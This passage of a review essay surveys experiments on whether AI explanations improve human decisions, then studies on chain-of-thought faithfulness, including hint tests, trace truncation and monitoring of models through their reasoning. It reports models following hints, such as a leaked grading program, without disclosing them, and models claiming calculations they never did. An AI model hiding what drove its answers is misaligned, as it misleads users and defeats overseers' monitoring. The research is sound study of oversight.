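The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first answer was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's help raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points for physicians who saw only the AI's prediction and 17.7 for those who also read a text explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with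 no explanation, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but their accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. This weakens the result as evidence for Xu and colleagues' view that expertise protects people from bad explanations. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. This measure is imperfect, since a physician who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the conditions would also count as deferential.

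The texts seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the texts and 0.08 without AI. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice and a text before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

### Where heat maps helped

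The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two visual inspection experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), every participant saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heat map. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

In the first experiment, Senoner and colleagues had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images, from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. Neither group took longer with the heat maps.

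The gains had different causes, as the rates at which people accepted advice show.

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

The factory workers accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, as explanations are meant to help people do, and 73% of those with heat maps outperformed the AI alone. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the evidence that workers could correctly overrule it comes from just those five.

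The radiologists mostly became more willing to follow the AI. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Going by the published rates, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays without heat maps and 10 with them.

The radiologists with heat maps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, which scored 82.2%, but they were right on only about 79% of the 50 X-rays, while the AI was right on 45, or 90%. The AI missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, and the average radiologist missed less than one. A hospital that worries most about missed cancers would want the radiologists, even though they raise more false alarms.

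In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Why the results differ

Expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with people who had no experience of it, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7-point gain among factory workers. In the skin experiments, physicians seemed less deferential than students on the same task. The lay people did a different and much easier task, so their results can't be compared directly with the physicians'.

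The results fit better with how easily people could check the explanation. Each factory worker had a photograph of a faultless board beside the board they were inspecting. If the heat map highlighted a spot, they could compare the board with the photograph and see whether a component was missing. The highlighted path in the maze was similarly easy to check.

A highlighted area on an X-ray narrows the search, but the radiologist still has to decide whether a shadow is a lesion. The explanations in the student experiment gave even less to check. A student could confirm that the patient had the symptoms in the explanation, but still had to know which drug was right for those symptoms.

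This account comes from comparing experiments that also differed in participants, AI accuracy and form of explanation. A direct test would give the same factory workers the same heat maps with and without the reference photograph. If the benefit comes from easy checking, removing the photograph should shrink it, especially on boards the AI gets wrong.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

Microsoft AI has reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outscored physicians on simulated cases. As AI systems improve, a doctor who disagrees with one is more likely to be wrong.

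Suppose the question is whether a patient has a disease. The doctor is right with probability d, the AI is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the doctor is right is

d(1 − p) / [d(1 − p) + p(1 − d)].

If the doctor and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the doctor is right in 50% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this falls to 17%, so a doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would usually make things worse. Catching every AI error would also add only five right answers per 100 cases, compared with 20 when the AI is right 80% of the time.

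This strengthens the case for explanations that simply make people follow the AI, at least when the only goal is higher average accuracy. But as with the fake hotel reviews, telling doctors the AI's success rate might work just as well.

Overriding an AI remains valuable where it is less accurate than its average. Suppose the same AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for patients over 80. When a doctor who is right 80% of the time for those patients disagrees with the AI, the doctor has a 73% chance of being right. A useful explanation would help the doctor recognise such cases, but the heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did not.

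## Explanations at work in an innovation contest and a fashion company

Researchers can count errors when they use medical cases with a known diagnosis, but many decisions at work have no known right answer when people make them. A contest jury can't know which ideas will succeed, and a clothing company finds out how many coats a shop needed only after the winter. Two field experiments tested explanations on decisions like these. In an innovation contest, written rationales led people to accept more of an AI's wrong rejections. In a fashion company, employees who could see how an algorithm worked rejected more of its advice and did worse.

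### Screening ideas for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly contests for social ventures, with up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment in MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The evaluators were 72 people affiliated with MIT Solve, whom the researchers called experts, and 156 community volunteers. They used a rubric to decide which of 48 submissions met the minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria were objective questions of fact, while others called for personal judgement. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and named the criteria behind each recommendation to fail.

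Evaluators judged submissions with no AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked in two of these three conditions, on randomly chosen submissions. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

One finding changed when the researchers revised their paper. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that AI advice led to better decisions than no AI, with or without rationales. In the newest version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, they report an improvement only from the bare recommendations. The experiment is the same, so the change presumably comes from the analysis. In both versions, rationales brought no gain over bare advice, so that comparison is more secure than the one between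 rationales and no AI.

The agreement rates below come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the newest version by the company Okoone. The override rates come from *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, in ESSEC Knowledge.

| Condition | Decisions that matched the AI's | Wrong rejections overridden | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
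| No AI | 54% | – | – |
| Bare recommendation | About 75% | 80% | Better than no AI |
| Recommendation and rationale | About 75% | 40% | No better than no AI |

A wrong rejection is an AI recommendation to fail a submission that the expert panel rated well. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation followed 20% of these, and those who also read a rationale followed 60%. This difference is hard to see in the overall agreement rate. If wrong rejections made up 5% of the advice, a 40-point rise in agreement with them would raise the overall rate by only two points.

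The contest had only 48 submissions, so the AI can't have wrongly rejected many. Dozens of people judged each one, but the two override rates may still depend on a few submissions and on how convincing GPT-4's argument for rejecting each of them was.

Rationales also led evaluators to pass fewer submissions that the panel would have failed, so part of their effect was to make people stricter. Whether that is a loss depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a first round, passing a weak idea wastes some of the next reviewer's time, while failing a strong one ends its chances. Suppose rationales cause four more wrong rejections and prevent four wrong passes. Accuracy stays the same, but if losing a good idea is five times as bad as reviewing a weak one, the net harm to the contest equals 16 wasted reviews. The researchers suggest that this strictness could be useful in fraud detection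 or quality control, where people may prefer to stop a doubtful case.

### Why the rationales persuaded

Results in the first version of the paper suggest how this happened. Evaluators followed GPT-4 about equally often with and without a rationale when it failed a submission on objective criteria, but 12 percentage points more often with a rationale when the criteria were subjective. An evaluator can check the application for a missing fact, but no passage in it settles whether an idea is original enough. The pattern resembles the one in the mazes, where explanations helped people who could easily check them.

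Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse movements. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a submission were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. The clicks don't show whether these evaluators found faults by looking closely or already disagreed and went looking for grounds.

In the newest version, the researchers conclude that rationales suppress useful overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification." They add that people weigh negative information more heavily than positive, and that a rejection is easier to justify because it commits nobody to anything. A fluent argument for rejection gives people a justification they can use.

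The affiliated evaluators and the volunteers reacted to the rationales in much the same way. This is weak evidence about whether expertise protects people, because the researchers defined experts by their connection to MIT Solve. The experts included employees and financial sponsors, and a sponsor may know no more about health care than a volunteer does.

### Four experts as the answer key

Four experts provided the benchmark, and a decision counted as wrong if it differed from theirs. This is reasonable for the contest's purposes. The first round is meant to select submissions that later reviewers will want to read, so the experts' opinion is close to what the evaluators were trying to predict.

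Agreement with the four experts is a limited guide to which ideas are good. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models ranked new ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. The best human put 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing and about 79% for the language models. Experts working under identical conditions varied widely, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.45. The ventures depended on the market's response, which may be easier to predict from a description than the success of a health project. Even so, the results give no reason to treat four experts' judgments as the correct answers.

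Experts also change their minds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) collected 7,938 ratings of early research ideas from 63 scientists in two waves. They reject the assumption that a scientist's rating is a fixed standard. A panel that met a month later might have passed different submissions.

The formula for disagreements between a doctor and an AI shows how much this could matter. Suppose the panel and the AI each judge an idea's real merit correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so half of the AI rejections counted as wrong would be right. If the panel is right 90% of the time and the AI still 70%, the panel is right in 79% of the disagreements.

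Random mistakes by the panel can't easily explain the gap between 80% and 40%, because the researchers used the same benchmark for both groups, and such mistakes would tend to shrink a difference in decision quality rather than create one. The finding would be misleading if GPT-4's rationales identified real flaws that the panel had missed, since evaluators would then have been right to follow them. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the rationales led people to reject ideas that experts liked, and weaker evidence that those ideas deserved to advance.

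### Persuasive rationales with known answers

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) avoids the problem of the panel by using cases with recorded outcomes. The experiment's 320 participants judged either whether a person earned above a certain income, based on census data, or whether a pupil had passed a class. GPT-4o supplied the predictions and was right in roughly 70% of cases.

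In each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationale appeared word by word so that people would read it. Each person made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each one and then learned the right answer.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral rationales than with none (p = 0.03), but the extreme rationales had no clear effect. Their exaggerated language may have put people off, so a plain, reasonable tone may be more persuasive.

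When an AI is right 70% of the time, extra reliance on it leaves accuracy unchanged only if the acceptance rate for wrong advice rises about 2.3 times as much as the rate for right advice. This fits an exploratory analysis, which found that much of the extra reliance was on cases where the AI was wrong. The share of people who outperformed the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral rationales and 23% with the two persuasive kinds, although this difference could be due to chance.

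These results support the contest's main finding that rationales can increase compliance without improving decisions, but they don't reproduce its largest effect, the halving of useful overrides. The tasks also differed from the contest in an important way. People learned the right answer after every decision, which isn't possible in an innovation contest, so they could discover that the AI was often wrong.

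### Energy forecasts with language models as the readers

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the same month in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but they used language models instead of human readers. A program forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP scores for 60 forecasts into short texts. The same two models then made 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

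| Task for the judge | Right without the text | Right with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in another experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

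In the first four rows the differences could be due to chance. The last row matters most. To make forecasts unreliable, Lukassen and colleagues altered the record of past consumption, lowering it in cold weeks and raising it in warm ones. The program then produced a forecast from this false data, and the text accurately described which inputs had influenced it. A reader who knows that French homes use more electricity in winter could notice the problem, but the text presented the inputs as normal.

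If "reliable" counts as acceptance, the judges' discrimination fell from 25 points without the text to about 13 with it. The texts were as faithful to the forecasting program as SHAP scores can be, so in this case an accurate account of the model's reasons made bad advice look sound.

Another test replaced each text with one about a different week. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence is weak, since the rise with the wrong text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

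The experiment can't confirm how people would behave. Lukassen and colleagues think the harm might be larger with human readers because fluent writing may sway them more easily, but a person who pays the household's electricity bill might spot a strange winter figure at once. The results apply more directly to systems in which one language model checks another's advice, because they suggest that adding a rationale can make the checker less likely to catch errors.

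### An opaque algorithm at a fashion company

The fashion company had nearly the opposite problem. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many of each product to send to each store. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* identifies the company as Tapestry, a New York group of lifestyle brands.

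The researchers compared two algorithms that performed about equally well. Employees could follow how one arrived at its recommendations but not how the other did. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations and performed better with it.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, of whom ten made the allocation decisions, two had developed the algorithms and two were managers. They propose two mechanisms.

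They call one of them overconfident troubleshooting. Employees who can see how an algorithm works overestimate how well they understand it, so they reject its recommendation because they think they can spot what it missed. Suppose a simple algorithm recommends sending 12 coats to a shop because the shop sold four a week over the last three weeks. An employee remembers that one of those weeks was unusually warm and sends 18. The employee may be right about the weather but doesn't know how much it affected sales, or whether colder weeks elsewhere already balance it out in the algorithm's overall performance. If the algorithm were opaque, the employee would see only the recommendation of 12 and have no reasoning to correct.

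The other mechanism is social proofing, or involving respected colleagues in developing and testing an algorithm. Employees who can't judge the opaque algorithm may trust it because people with the same knowledge and experience helped to build it. On this account, their reason for following a recommendation concerns the algorithm's origins rather than the recommendation itself.

The interviews make both mechanisms plausible but don't test either. If employees accepted the opaque algorithm because colleagues were involved, the same involvement might have led them to accept the interpretable one. The experiment also compared two different algorithms, so something other than seeing the workings may have influenced employees. A cleaner test would use one algorithm, show its workings to half the employees, and separately vary whether employees knew that respected colleagues had tested it.

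### Why the explanations failed in opposite directions

People overruled the AI too little in the contest and too much in the fashion company. One likely reason is that the explanations differed in content. GPT-4's rationales were arguments for its recommendation, so readers who found them convincing had a reason to comply. Readers could see how the interpretable algorithm had reached a number, and those who understood this could think of factors it had left out.

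The same difference could arise at the bank. An officer with 40 files to read may simply agree with an argument for refusal such as "Her recent missed payments suggest that another loan would overstretch her." If the officer instead sees the rule "refuse if repayments exceed 30% of income", they may object that this applicant will soon pay off her car. In both cases the officer feels they understand the recommendation but may understand it less well than they think.

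The kind of explanation can't be the only factor. In the experiment on apartment prices, people who saw a simple model's weights followed its advice about as closely as people who didn't. But those participants estimated prices as a one-off task, while the fashion employees allocated products for a living and had their own theories about what sells. The contest's evaluators were also seeing each idea for the first time. People probably need both to see an algorithm's rule and to have some confidence in their own knowledge before they correct it.

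The form of the decision may matter too. An evaluator had to pass or fail a submission, so disagreeing with GPT-4 meant reversing its decision, whereas an employee could change 12 coats to 14, which hardly feels like overruling a recommendation. Many small changes across hundreds of stores can still worsen performance.

### When an explanation mentions gender

A study led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas at Austin comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation's content. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, participants read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. An AI made a recommendation, and some participants saw highlighted words that had supposedly influenced it. One group saw words relevant to the job, and another saw words related to gender.

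People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words related to gender. Those who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI had no gender bias and were less likely to overrule it. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

A reason that seems legitimate can still hide bias, because a model can infer gender from job-related words that men and women use at different rates. A suspicious reason also doesn't show that a particular recommendation is wrong. For example, a bank's model that gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes may still be right about most of those applicants.

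Fairness, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to overrule an AI. Participants in Chan's lending experiment overrode profitable advice when they saw that the AI had penalised borrowers for race or gender, and many people would defend that choice even if it lost money. But De-Arteaga said in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* that the explanations in the Texas study didn't lead to fairer decisions either.

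De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend giving people cues more directly related to fairness and telling them about the limits of the model's data. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) provides some support for this, reporting a benefit from explanations designed to address fairness itself in an experiment on parole decisions.

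## Whether a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer

Unlike most written rationales, a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input when generating the answer. In many experiments, however, the chain of thought has left out something that changed the answer, so it is not always a complete record of how the model decided.

### Why language models write out their steps

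A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes each token in a forward pass, which can do only a limited amount of computation. Some problems need more steps than fit into one pass, but the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically works out that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, writes this down, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

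Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. If this training rewards only correct final answers, it doesn't directly train the model to describe its own computation accurately.

A chain of thought can fail as an explanation in two ways. The model may have settled on the answer before writing, so that the chain of thought only justifies it. Or part of the computation that decides the answer may happen inside the forward passes and never appear in the chain of thought. In the loan case, the chain of thought might contain correct arithmetic on income, rent and repayments, while the applicant's postcode, which appears nowhere in it, makes the model more likely to refuse.

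### The hint test

Researchers usually look for such omissions with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a 2026 replication from the AI safety group Redwood Research, includes a full example. The question was about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, understood that she would die without it and showed no sign of depression. Option B was to ask a court to appoint a guardian, and option C was to respect her refusal. The clue was a few lines of code that looked like a leaked grading program and accepted only B.

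DeepSeek-R1's trace contained repeated arguments for C but kept returning to the code. One line reads, "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that." The trace came back to C in its last lines, but the model answered B. The response that followed justified B by the need for an independent assessment of the patient and did not mention the code.

Two language models disagreed about whether this trace was faithful. Claude Opus 4.8 judged it faithful because the trace mentions the code, which led the model to abandon C. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the model argues against relying on the code and ends at C. The published rates depend on many such judgements.

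### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

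Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate that a model had disclosed the hint.

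Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace mentioned the hint and relied on it. The share of traces that did both ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. A second method searched each trace for phrases indicating the same thing and passed the unclear cases to three other language models.

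| Hint | What the model read | Faithful, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, by phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag labelled "answer key" contains this option | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
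| Unauthorised access | Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most in cases involving the professor's opinion. The phrase search counts any trace that mentions the opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. A trace can include the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, yet still end with the professor's answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, shows that the choice of method also changes the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

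Published rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), and 75% or 95% in Young's study, depending on the method. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed between the studies. Comparisons within one study are safer. In Chua and Evans's study, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, so reasoning models do seem to disclose more.

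The Redwood replication covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini. Anthropic had written in its reports that its recent models hardly followed such hints any more, which would make the test useless. Redwood's researchers found that every model still followed them, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. AI agents did most of the work, following a human's design, and the person in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

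All thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hints pointed to a wrong answer than when they pointed to the right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first got wrong, and a model sometimes solves such a question on a second attempt without needing the hint. When they dropped the questions that a model could sometimes solve alone, the gap shrank to 19 points. If the remaining gap holds outside the test, it helps the loan officer, who most needs to know about a hidden influence when it has led to a bad recommendation.

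### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), tested whether the model used the reasoning it wrote, whereas the hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves something out. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

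In one problem used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original reasoning multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but not in the question. The model continued from the false figure, got 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options. The correct figure was still in the question, so the model was clearly relying on the written steps.

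Other tasks gave very different results. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
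| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model could answer the science questions without writing anything, so its written reasoning had little effect on those answers. Its answers to the algebra problems depended on the reasoning much more. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly raised accuracy.

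Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether it helped only by giving the model more computing time. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the content of the text mattered. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models solved more problems with meaningless filler, particularly after training with it, so this result may not hold for every model.

Model size also made a difference. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that, among Lanham and colleagues' models, one with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than smaller or larger ones did. A larger model can probably solve more of these problems in a single pass. If so, a school science question might reveal a good deal about a smaller model's reasoning even when it reveals nothing about a large model's.

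A chain of thought may be accurate even if the answer stays the same in these tests. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144, and still answers 12 when that line is removed. The model may have memorised the answer and also be able to calculate it, using one route when the other is blocked. The deleted line could have accurately described one of those routes.

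### How a model added 36 and 59

A more direct approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identified patterns of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that corresponded to particular concepts and traced how they influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, it used two parallel paths. One estimated the total, the other computed that the last digit was 5, and combining them gave 95.

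When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation is a written rationale and not a chain of thought.

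Anthropic's other examples do involve a chain of thought. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model as well as in the text. For the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign that it had. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

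The method captures only part of a model's computation, so it could have missed a calculation. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work, so the method is impractical for a loan file and a trace of several thousand words.

### Useful to the model, hard for people to read

Even a faithful trace would not be much use to people who couldn't follow it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning text for questions about which events happened at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct derivations produced by a program. They trained four small language models on each kind and tested how many questions the models got right. R1's traces worked best for three of the four models,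 and the program's derivations were among the worst.

The researchers also had 100 people rate the texts on a five-point scale. Each person saw five examples of a single kind.

| Statement | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |

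People found the program's derivations easiest to follow and R1's traces hardest, which is nearly the reverse of how useful they were for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. The experiment tested what helps other models learn, so it doesn't show that R1 itself would do worse if it wrote more clearly.

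The researchers give the second row too little attention. People who saw summaries of under 100 words reported fewer gaps than people who saw the full traces, even though a summary that short has to leave out most of a long trace. Readers can't notice what a summary omits if they never see the original.

### Summaries add a second gap

This matters because many users never see a full trace. Redwood's researchers report that all the GPT and Gemini models they tested, and the newest Claude models, show only a summary of their reasoning. Something that influenced the answer can therefore be left out of the trace, or appear in the trace and be dropped from the summary. Suppose the trace mentions the applicant's postcode in 75% of the cases where it mattered, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. The officer would then see the postcode mentioned in 60% of the cases where it mattered.

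The summaries also make the newest results harder to interpret. If a summary of GPT-5.6's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, outside researchers can't tell whether the trace did, so the low rates for that model could partly reflect the summarising.

Young measured a similar loss between the trace and the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a brief answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, people who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions.

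### The dispute over whether a trace explains

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. In their view, an explanation's steps should be sound, the answer should depend on them, and they should include every relevant cause. They collect evidence that chains of thought fail each requirement. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and later use the correct figure, 13, without correcting the error. It may keep its answer when a step is removed, or leave out a hint that changed its answer.

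They suspect the cause is how these models are built. A language model processes information along many paths in parallel, and a step-by-step text can describe at most one of them. More training may therefore not solve the problem, although they acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models. They also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They support the continued use of traces, which can help experts check an answer or find a bug, but they want tests of whether the steps affect the answer before anyone relies on them as an explanation.

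Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as false, though any short text about a vast computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test marked as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. When models were allowed to generate more text, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the text never mentions the hint.

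That last finding supports their case that the text affects the answer, but it gives users little reassurance. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can bias a series of small choices while each step still looks plausible. A loan model influenced by a postcode might call €840 of spare income "tight" for one applicant and "adequate" for another. The word "tight" would then lead to the refusal, but an officer checking for logical errors would find none.

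The strongest evidence for the value of written steps comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were obvious, while others took work, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

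The researchers also measured whether each model could decipher the clue without writing anything. They examined 21,272 runs with clues the model couldn't decipher this way, and found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR is mainly interested in using traces to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. A second model that read only the problem, trace and answer detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue.

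This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". In its trace, the model says the numbers came from a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and gets 23. METR counts this as faithful because the trace includes the calculation, even though the dream is made up. When the researchers counted a trace as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues, which may have led the models to mention them more often.

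The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of influence. METR copied clues from Anthropic's tests and found that the models could use them without writing out any steps, so the models had no need to mention the clues. A calculation that takes several steps is much more likely to appear in the text, because the model needs the text to do it.

A trace is therefore most likely to show the loan officer the sums, which the officer can check anyway. It is less likely to show that a postcode or an earlier refusal changed the decision, since a model can react to either without writing anything down. The bank can test for this by changing the postcode, running the application several times, and comparing the recommendations.

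## What happens when people are shown the reasoning trace

A trace that leaves out the postcode could still be useful if reading it helped the loan officer spot bad recommendations. Many chat products already show users a trace or a summary of one, and their makers present this as transparency. Researchers have recently begun to test whether seeing a trace improves people's decisions.

### The logic-problem experiment

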